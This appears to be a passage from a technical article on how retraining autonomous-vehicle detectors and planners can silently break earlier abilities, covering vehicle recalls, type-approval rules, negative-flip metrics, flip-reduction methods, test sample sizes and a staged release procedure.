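Tesla traced the fault to communication between two chips in the car, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). If one chip had been asleep while the car was parked in certain standby modes, the new release could leave the two chips disconnected when the car woke up. The neural networks that processed video on the affected chip then ran less consistently and sometimes estimated negative speeds for other vehicles, which could make the car brake for a collision that was not going to happen.

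Tesla responded within hours. It cancelled the release for cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, returned the software to an earlier version, or did both. Engineers reproduced the fault the same day, tested a corrected release overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. The recall covered 11,728 vehicles. Tesla had received 39 customer reports that were or might be related, and it knew of no crashes or injuries.

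This wasn't forgetting either. The networks gave wrong results because of how they were running, and Tesla did not mention any change to their training. A test of the networks alone, on recorded video, would probably have missed the fault, since it appeared only after the car woke from standby.

A maker would probably take longer to notice a forgotten class than Tesla took to notice its fault. Tesla's cars braked hard on empty roads and sounded a warning chime, which drivers noticed immediately. A car that has stopped recognizing wheelchair users behaves normally until it meets one, and even then an attentive driver may brake first and never report the failure. Waymo's school-bus fault, which appeared only in a particular situation, took far longer to diagnose than Tesla's.

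The withdrawal also left some cars without automatic emergency braking for about a day. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so the equivalent would be to remove it from the road.

### Repairs are updates too

Every software repair could cause a new regression. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Seven did so in one day, passing between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had prioritized avoiding other hazards too highly, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The repair, for 3,871 vehicles, included better recognition of construction zones.

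Waymo may have retrained a neural network to improve recognition, though new rules for interpreting the network's output could also have improved it. If Waymo retrained a network, it would have needed to check that the cars still recognized everything else as well as before.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, made a similar change that summer. One of its cars had driven through heavy smoke into the scene of a fire, and on 15 July the company sent an update to improve smoke detection to all 105 of its vehicles on public roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers software in use since 23 April. Zoox did not state whether earlier versions had handled smoke better, so the case can't be counted as a regression caused by an update.

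Waymo needed another repair for closed roads after the one in June. In November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo halted freeway driving across the country and filed two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, for which it was still developing a repair. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. A car had followed an officer's directions but then briefly lost sight of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had completed the update for this problem almost two weeks before it filed the recall. The two recalls covered its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety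 Recalls On The Same Day*.

Side effects are harder to catch in an urgent update because there is less time to look for problems unrelated to the one being repaired. Waymo released the school-bus repair outside its normal schedule, and Tesla tested its correction in a single night, both with good reason.

### Who has to approve a retrained model?

In Europe and many other places, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. Much of this process, called type approval, follows regulations that countries agree on at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The United States lets makers certify their own vehicles and intervenes after a defect appears. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards that makers can use to show they have worked carefully, but it does not approve vehicles.

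| Rule or standard | Status | Does a retrained model need fresh approval? | Must the maker show that it still detects each old class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156, software updates | In force since January 2021 | Only if the update affects an approved characteristic | No general requirement |
| UN Regulation 185, automated driving | Adopted in June 2026 | Probably, if it changes what the authority approved | Possibly, as part of a wider safety case |
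| US federal rules | In force, with new standards planned | No | No, but a dangerous loss could lead to a recall |
| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024, due for revision | ISO gives no approvals | Depends on the maker's safety argument |
| ISO 21448, safety without a fault | Published in 2022 | ISO gives no approvals | Depends on the maker's safety argument |

### Software updates under type approval

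UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers how vehicle makers manage software updates, but it does not set accuracy targets for detectors. It applies to updates made in a workshop as well as over the air, according to a guide by the software company itemis. Each approved system can carry an identification number for the software relevant to its approval. For every update, the vehicle maker must assess whether it affects the existing approval.

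If it does, the authority has to extend the approval or grant a new one, according to a presentation by Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis. Zastrow also asked for more uniform national laws, so that makers could send such updates to cars already registered. Details of the system are still under discussion. Under a working document summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, an approval would need its own software number whenever the maker assesses that approval during an update, unless the maker plans no software updates for the system concerned.

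The EU phased in these requirements. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, gives July 2022 as the start date for new vehicle types whose makers planned to update approved characteristics after registration. The requirements have covered all new types since July 2024. In July 2026 they were extended to new complete vehicles whose makers send such updates, including vehicles of older types.

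The maker is the first to assess whether an update affects a vehicle's approval, and it could easily miss the effects of forgetting. Training a detector to recognize e-scooters can also change how it responds to pedestrians, but the engineer who adds the new class may see no connection with the approval for emergency braking. The maker would therefore have to test the old classes before it could honestly record that the update has no effect on the approval.

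A separate regulation, UN Regulation 152 on automatic emergency braking in cars, comes closest to requiring detection of particular classes. It includes tests with targets that represent a car, a pedestrian and a bicycle. If someone repeated these tests, a detector that could no longer detect pedestrians at all would fail, but one that had lost only the ability to detect people in wheelchairs could pass.

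Regulation 156 also requires a vehicle to be able to restore its earlier software, or enter a safe state, if an update fails or stops halfway. This protects against a broken installation, but it wouldn't be triggered by a model that has forgotten a class, because that model installs normally.

### The new UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), they cover cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles, and the main regulation is number 185. It did not take effect immediately. Under the treaty text in a notice from the United Nations (2026), a regulation takes effect on the date it specifies, for countries that have not objected or chosen to delay.

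The manufacturer must run a safety management system and present a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A parallel proposal for a global technical regulation contains similar duties. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists validation in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, then monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in service.

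These rules concern the safety of the whole driving task. A maker could support its safety case with scores for each class or with other evidence, such as a backup system that stops for any obstacle. Either way, a careful authority would presumably ask which parts of that case the maker had rechecked after retraining.

Monitoring vehicles in service is useful, but it finds faults only after they are on the road. Waymo was monitoring its vehicles in 2025, yet police had issued a dozen citations by the time the company found and repaired the school-bus fault.

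UN experts have also begun to list the risks of AI in vehicles. Their April 2026 catalogue, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has 23 entries, including insufficient test coverage and distribution shift, in which the world no longer resembles the training data. Forgetting is almost the opposite, because the model changes while the pedestrians stay the same, so a manufacturer that only watched for changes on the road could miss it. Insufficient test coverage better describes the danger of forgetting. The catalogue points to standards that may help with each risk, but it does not impose requirements.

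### The United States

Waymo did not need federal approval for its August release or the repair that followed. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and can release a retrained model without asking NHTSA first.

NHTSA requires any maker that uses an over-the-air update to repair an unreasonable safety risk to file a recall notice as well, according to a statement quoted by InsideEVs. The notice can follow the repair, as it did when Waymo filed its school-bus report 23 days after the last affected car received the new software. If a detector lost the ability to detect pedestrians, that would very probably count as a safety defect, but the maker or NHTSA would have to discover it before a report was required.

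States can act too, as California did with its freeway ban, but that ban also followed incidents on the road. TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that NHTSA hopes to finish broader competency standards for autonomous vehicles before President Trump's current term ends. Those standards could in principle include tests for particular kinds of road user.

### ISO standards

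Two ISO documents come closer to the problem of forgetting than the legal rules do. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, deals with safety risks from AI components in mass-produced vehicles, and explicitly includes trained models. It covers "output insufficiencies", and a detector that no longer finds pedestrians would be a clear example. The document describes properties that a maker can use to argue that its system is free of unreasonable risk. It focuses on machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, so the maker has to work out what evidence a retrained detector needs.

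ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as intended but isn't good enough for the situation, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Tesla's chip fault was a malfunction, which falls under an older standard, ISO 26262. A detector forgetting a class fits ISO 21448 better, because the car can fail to detect a pedestrian even though its sensors work and its software runs without errors.

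The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to make the known hazardous situations safe and to find the unknown ones. An update can undo some of that work. If the old detector reliably found pedestrians at night, the developer would have listed that situation as known and safe. If the new detector misses them, the situation is hazardous again, but the developer's records will still list it as safe until someone repeats the test.

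## Which tests would catch the loss before release?

Repeating the old tests shows whether a detector's average scores have changed. To find out what an update broke, a developer has to run the deployed and updated models on the same labelled scenes and compare their detections object by object.

### Counting negative flips

A negative flip is a single test case that the deployed model gets right and the updated model gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the negative flip rate (NFR) for image classifiers:

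NFR = (cases the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases).

A negative flip is an object that the deployed model finds and the updated model misses, and a positive flip is the reverse. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, of which the deployed model finds 950 and the updated model finds 960. The updated model may have gained 10 pedestrians and lost none, or gained 30 and lost 20. Recall rises by one percentage point in both cases, but the negative flip rate is 0% in the first and 2% in the second.

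In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) point out that the drop in accuracy from one model to the next equals the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate. Zero forgetting can therefore mean that nothing changed, or that gains cancelled out losses. In their tests, updates made with standard methods for reducing forgetting still caused up to 3–6% of malware samples to get past a detector that had caught them before.

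For a detector, the developer must first define what counts as finding an object. A workable rule counts an object as found if the model returns a box of the right class with an IoU of at least 0.5 and a confidence above the threshold used in the vehicle, and each box can match only one object. The confidence threshold matters because AP depends only on how a model ranks its boxes. If an update lowered every pedestrian score by the same amount, AP would stay the same, but the car could miss many pedestrians whose scores had been just above the threshold.

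Detections of objects near the threshold also come and go without any update. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022), a study of consistency in detectors, gives an example with two images taken 0.03 seconds apart. The detector finds three of the four people in each image, but not the same three. It is therefore better to count flips per object over several seconds than per frame. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) uses a suitable measure, the share of frames in which a system detects a given obstacle. If a pedestrian's share falls from 28 of 30 frames to 25, the change may be noise, but a fall to 3 is a loss.

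This count leaves out false alarms, because a box that matches no object can't be a flip. The developer has to compare those separately.

### Why a better model still breaks things

Retraining on all the old and new data prevents catastrophic forgetting, but it doesn't prevent negative flips, which are inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan and colleagues trained the same small network twice on the same 1,000 classes of photographs, changing only the random starting weights. The error rates were 30.2% and 30.3%, yet 6.4% of the images were negative flips. Replacing the network with a larger one reduced the error rate to 25.9%, but 4.9% of the images were still negative flips.

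Many different sets of weights fit the training data about equally well, and each gets different images wrong. In *ELODI*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022) compared the raw class scores of independently trained networks and found two kinds of negative flip. The old model had classified some images by a narrow margin, so a small change in their scores was enough to flip them. It had classified others by a wide margin, but their scores happened to change a lot.

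Adding classes makes flips more likely. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) explains this with the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian 5 for "pedestrian" and 3 for "cyclist", a margin of 2. If the updated model also gives the same pedestrian 4.5 for a new class, "e-scooter rider", the margin falls to 0.5, and a slightly unusual pose could flip the answer.

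In one experiment, the old model recognized 500 classes, and the new model was a larger network trained on all the data for 1,000. The error rate on the old classes fell from 25.6% to 22.3%. Even so, 6.1% of the old-class images were classified correctly by the old model and incorrectly by the new one.

### Reducing the number of flips

Distillation can reduce flips, but ordinary distillation also teaches the new model the old one's mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore gave extra weight to the training images that the old model had classified correctly:

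weight = α + β if the old model was right, and α if it was wrong.

They called this focal distillation. With α = 1 and β = 5, a correct answer from the old model counts six times as much as a wrong one. The table shows their results for the small network trained twice.

| Method | Error rate of new model | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.1% | 3.9% |
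| Distillation on correct answers only (α = 0, β = 1) | 31.5% | 5.3% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Ensembles of 16 networks | 26.0% | 1.7% |

Focal distillation was much less effective when the update added classes. With 500 new classes, the best version cut the flip rate only from 8.1% to 7.1%.

An even narrower method applies distillation only to the training examples that the new model currently flips. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) used it on text classifiers in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* and cut the flip rate by about a third on average.

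Ricci and colleagues widen the old classes' margins directly. They add a fixed bonus to the scores of the new classes during training, so an old class must outscore them by more to be predicted, and then remove the bonus afterwards. Because the bonus makes the new classes harder to learn, they also distil from a second model trained normally on all classes. In the experiment with 1,000 classes, this reduced the flip rate from 6.1% to 3.5% and slightly lowered the overall error rate.

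An ensemble averages the scores of several networks trained separately. The random parts of their scores tend to cancel out, so the variance they add to the average shrinks in proportion to the number of networks. However, both the deployed and updated models must be ensembles, and running 16 detectors at once is hardly practical in a car. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by training a single network to reproduce the ensemble's highest scores.

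Weight interpolation needs the least computation of these methods. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) start from the old weights, train on the old and new data together, and then average the old and new weights. The average has the same form as in *DuET*, but a single α sets the old model's share throughout the network, and the developer can try many values of α without retraining. On a set of banking questions, when the update added only more examples of known classes, interpolation reduced the flip rate from 3.0% to 0.8% and lowered accuracy by less than a point. When the update added a fourth topic to a classifier of news articles, interpolation did not improve on the flip rate of plain retraining (3.6% against 3.5%). The old weights contain no information about the new class, so moving towards them quickly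 reduces accuracy on that class.

All these results come from photo or text classifiers. The same losses could be applied to the classification part of a detector, where most forgetting occurs, but these experiments don't show how well that would work.

A release rule of "no flips" is also unrealistic. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) reports that eliminating negative flips completely is infeasible even on small datasets. A fairer reference is the number of flips that chance alone produces, which the developer can measure by retraining the deployed model on its original data with a different random seed. If retraining produces flips on 2% of pedestrians and the update produces them on 6%, the update itself has probably done some damage.

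### What happened when researchers updated driving planners

The most thorough test of updates against a deployed model is *Continual Drive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which studied planners, neural networks that take a list of tracked objects, a map and a route, and return a path for the car. The benchmark did not cover perception, so its results show how well different tests detect damage, but not how much a detector forgets.

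They used two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, and simulated a series of updates with recorded drives from the nuPlan dataset. Each planner trained on seven groups of driving scenarios in turn, such as following other cars or waiting in traffic. There were four ways of updating:

- full fine-tuning;
- training small adapters while the rest of the network stayed frozen;
- adapters with replay of 512 stored samples per earlier group;
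- adapters with restrictions on the direction of the weight changes.

They ran each method twice in one order, with different random seeds, and once in reverse, for a total of 24 runs.

The planners were scored in two ways. An open-loop test compares the planned path with the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car for 20 seconds, and its earlier decisions affect the situations it faces later. The closed-loop score runs from 0 to 1. A scenario also counts as passed if the car causes no collision, stays on the road, drives in the right direction and makes enough progress.

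PlanTF's open-loop error was lower than the deployed model's in 6 of its 12 runs, but its closed-loop score was worse in all 12. The average drop in closed-loop score was statistically clear, but some of the individual drops were not. The six runs with lower open-loop error were the four in reverse order and the two with replay in the other order. A developer who released every model with a lower open-loop error would have approved six updates that drove worse in simulation.

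The table compares the final models with the deployed ones in the main series of runs, using 56 closed-loop scenarios.

| Planner and method | Score before | Score after | Passes lost | Passes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, full fine-tuning | 0.528 | 0.258 | 19 | 4 |
| PlanTF, adapters | 0.528 | 0.378 | 12 | 4 |
| PlanTF, adapters with replay | 0.528 | 0.454 | 9 | 5 |
| PlanTF, adapters with restrictions | 0.528 | 0.406 | 9 | 3 |
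| Diffusion Planner, full fine-tuning | 0.823 | 0.538 | 14 | 3 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters | 0.823 | 0.318 | 28 | 2 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters with replay | 0.823 | 0.828 | 1 | 2 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters with restrictions | 0.823 | 0.832 | 1 | 3 |

Diffusion Planner had passed 48 scenarios before the updates, so the unprotected adapters lost more than half of them. Most of this damage came from the update on stationary traffic, which happened to come last. When the order was reversed, later updates repaired most of the damage, and the unprotected adapters ended at 0.776, close to replay's 0.786. The final score alone would not have shown that one of the intermediate models was badly damaged, and a company might have released that model.

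Li and colleagues then tested the eight final models from the main series on a larger set of 630 scenarios. All scored below the deployed models, including Diffusion Planner with replay (0.820 against 0.851). Training on all seven groups together recovered much of the loss but didn't beat the deployed models. This training left out the original training data, so it wasn't full retraining.

### What backward transfer misses

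Researchers often report backward transfer (BWT), which is average forgetting with the sign reversed. It compares the score for each group of classes after the final update with its score just after the update that introduced it.

A developer is more interested in the change from the deployed model. Write Q(i, j) for the score after i updates on the group taught by update j, with Q(0, j) for the deployed model. For K groups, the average change is

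Δ_final = [1 / K] × Σ [ Q(K, j) − Q(0, j) ], summed over j = 1 to K.

Li and colleagues split this change into two parts:

Δ_final = Δ_learned + [(K − 1) / K] × BWT.

Δ_learned is the average of Q(j, j) − Q(0, j), the change in score on each group from the deployed model to the model just trained on that group. Backward transfer omits this change. Suppose a deployed planner scores 0.80 on roundabouts. Four updates on other scenarios lower this to 0.55, and then an update on roundabouts raises it to 0.60, where it stays. Backward transfer for roundabouts is zero, although the planner scores 0.20 lower than it did when deployed.

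Something similar happened to PlanTF. Averaged over its 12 runs, Δ_learned was −0.130 and backward transfer only −0.007, so the total change was about −0.135. Backward transfer did not capture almost all of this loss. The average also hid many changes in individual scenarios, since the planner lost 116 passes and gained 117 in the comparisons used to calculate backward transfer.

Average forgetting can have the same blind spot in detectors. It works for classes from the first stage, because the deployed model's score is their reference, but it can miss damage when updates add new conditions for classes the detector can already detect. If an update on night images damages pedestrian detection on highways, and a later update on highway images repairs only part of the damage, the measure uses the partly repaired score as its reference.

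Li and colleagues also left one group of scenarios out of every update. Diffusion Planner with replay forgot little of what it was trained on, but its open-loop error on the excluded group rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres. A change in how they stored the weights may have caused part of the rise, but developers still have good reason to test scenarios that were not used in any update.

### When a better detector makes braking worse

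In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Pham Cong and Luong (2026) did the opposite experiment. They kept the driving software fixed and improved the detector, mainly by running the same YOLO model on sharper images. Simple software then decided whether the car should keep its speed, slow down or brake hard. They scored each decision against the one the labelled scene required.

The sharper images changed the braking score in 2,893 of 34,149 nuScenes frames and made it worse in 47% of those. Three switches to a clearly better detector also made the score worse in 41–44% of the frames they affected. In one frame, the better detector found a bus that the weaker one had missed. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software misjudged its position from the image and braked hard.

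False alarms were the other main cause. In a test on 85 of the 850 scenes, the software reacted to a new false alarm in 76% of the frames where braking got worse. A release test that counted only missed objects would not detect these false alarms.

The detectors were not trained on driving images, and estimating distance from a single camera is error-prone, so the percentages may not apply to a production system. The experiment also judged one decision at a time. When Pham Cong and Luong continued 70 cases for eight seconds in simulation, the outcome agreed with the single decision in 57% of them, which is not clearly better than chance. Scoring single frames therefore cannot replace closed-loop tests.

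### How many objects does a test need?

Suppose recall for pedestrians falls from 95% to 94%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and at most a 5% chance of reporting a change if there is none. If each model has its own test set, the number of pedestrians needed per model is about

n = 7.85 × [ r_old (1 − r_old) + r_new (1 − r_new) ] / (r_old − r_new)²,

where r stands for recall and 7.85 is the constant for those two error rates. This gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.0001, or about 8,200.

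If both models see the same pedestrians, only the flips matter, because a pedestrian whom both models find or both miss doesn't help to tell them apart. With negative flip rate f₋ and positive flip rate f₊, the number is about

n = 7.85 × (f₋ + f₊) / (f₋ − f₊)².

For rates of 2% and 1%, this gives 7.85 × 0.03 / 0.0001, or about 2,350. The reduction depends on how similar the models are. If the rates were 5% and 4%, recall would still fall by one point, but the test would need about 7,100 pedestrians. Methods that reduce flips therefore also make updates easier to test.

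Larger losses need far fewer objects. The table assumes a positive flip rate of 1%.

| Fall in recall | Objects per model, separate test sets | Objects, same test set |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 94% | 8,200 | 2,350 |
| 95% to 90% | 430 | 220 |
| 95% to 85% | 140 | 95 |

A few dozen examples are enough to detect the complete loss of a class, but small losses in rare classes are much harder to detect. *CLAD* has one pedestrian for every 44 highway images, so collecting 2,350 pedestrians at that rate would take about 104,000 images. A test set with 488 trucks, the number in KITTI's training scans, could reliably detect a fall of about three points but not a one-point fall.

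These figures assume independent objects, so thirty frames of one pedestrian count as roughly one case.

McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether flips could be due to chance. If the update made no difference overall, each flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. A split as uneven as Diffusion Planner's 28 losses and 2 gains would then occur about once in a million trials, while one at least as uneven as PlanTF's 9 losses and 5 gains with replay would occur 42% of the time. If all the flips are losses, it takes at least six to pass the usual 5% threshold.

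With a very rare class, the developer may see no failures. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. An updated detector that finds all 300 wheelchair users in a test set could still miss up to about 1% of wheelchair users in general. If the fleet encountered 1,000 a day, it could miss up to about ten of them daily. With only 30 wheelchair users in the test, the limit is about 10%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a miss.

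### A release procedure

A sensible procedure starts with quick tests on recorded data, which can reveal a badly damaged model early enough to stop its release, and then moves to slower, more realistic tests.

**Per-class limits** set a minimum recall for each class and a maximum drop from the deployed model, so that gains for cars can't offset losses for pedestrians. Important subgroups, including children, wheelchair users and distant pedestrians, need their own limits. This test would catch the kind of forgetting seen in most laboratory experiments, but it would miss losses in a subgroup that nobody labelled separately and small losses in any group with few examples. It also produces false alarms. Testing ten classes in five conditions takes 50 comparisons, and at the 5% level two or three would fail by chance. For safety-critical classes, investigating a few false alarms is probably better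 than relaxing the threshold.

The developer should keep a **frozen regression set**, a fixed collection of scenes that is never used for training. It should include past failures, such as the school buses in Waymo's recall, and ordinary situations that the deployed model handles well. *Zeno* (2023) describes interviews with 18 people who build machine-learning systems. All of them updated their models, but teams often ran evaluations inconsistently and with different tools, which made regressions hard to find. One team discovered that a Google speech service had stopped transcribing words such as "um" after an update. A car maker that buys its detector from a supplier could have the same problem.

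A regression set made up only of cases that the deployed model gets right will make any replacement look worse, because those cases can only change from right to wrong. In Yan and colleagues' experiment with two equally good networks, the second misclassified about 9% of the images that the first classified correctly. The developer should compare the number of new errors with the number caused by a change of random seed. The set also can't reveal failures in situations that nobody thought to include, and it becomes less useful if developers keep adjusting models until they pass.

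**Closed-loop simulation runs the whole driving system**, so it shows whether missing a pedestrian leads to late braking or whether a backup catches the error. It can also reveal harm from components that did not change. Li and colleagues recommend using these runs to decide whether an update is acceptable and using open-loop tests only to detect a collapse. But a detector might recognize simulated pedestrians and miss real ones, because the images differ. The number of scenarios also limits sensitivity. With 56 scenarios, the planner tests could not reliably detect changes in the closed-loop score smaller than about 0.14 to 0.17.

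**The updated model can run silently**, processing live sensor data while the deployed model controls the car. This tests it on real roads without putting anyone at risk, and people need to check only the cases where the two models disagree. With flip rates of 2% and 1%, there would be about 300 such cases per 10,000 objects.

Silent running would miss objects that neither model finds. *Failing to Learn* (2017) notes that errors on new data go undetected without extra human labels, and proposes looking for objects that disappear between frames or appear in only one of two cameras. Automatic warning signs may not replace the labels. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined confidence and disagreement between versions as possible signs of a negative flip in language models, and found no universal predictor. Silent running also can't show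 how the car would have behaved under the updated model.

Detecting a loss on rare classes also takes a long time. If each car encounters a tractor once every 500 days, 1,000 cars would take 110 days to encounter the 220 tractors needed to detect a five-point drop.

In a **staged release**, a small group of cars receives the update first, and the developer decides in advance what would stop the rollout. This can expose faults that depend on the vehicle itself, like Tesla's failure after standby. The 3/n limit still applies, so if the first group passes 60 stopped school buses without an incident, the true failure rate could still be 5%.

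Before releasing the update, the developer saves the deployed model's weights along with the thresholds, tracker settings and monitors tuned to it, and tests rolling back to them. Restoring the weights alone could leave the old detector running with settings meant for the new one. A rollback also removes the new class and any repairs that came with the update, and it helps only after someone has noticed the loss.
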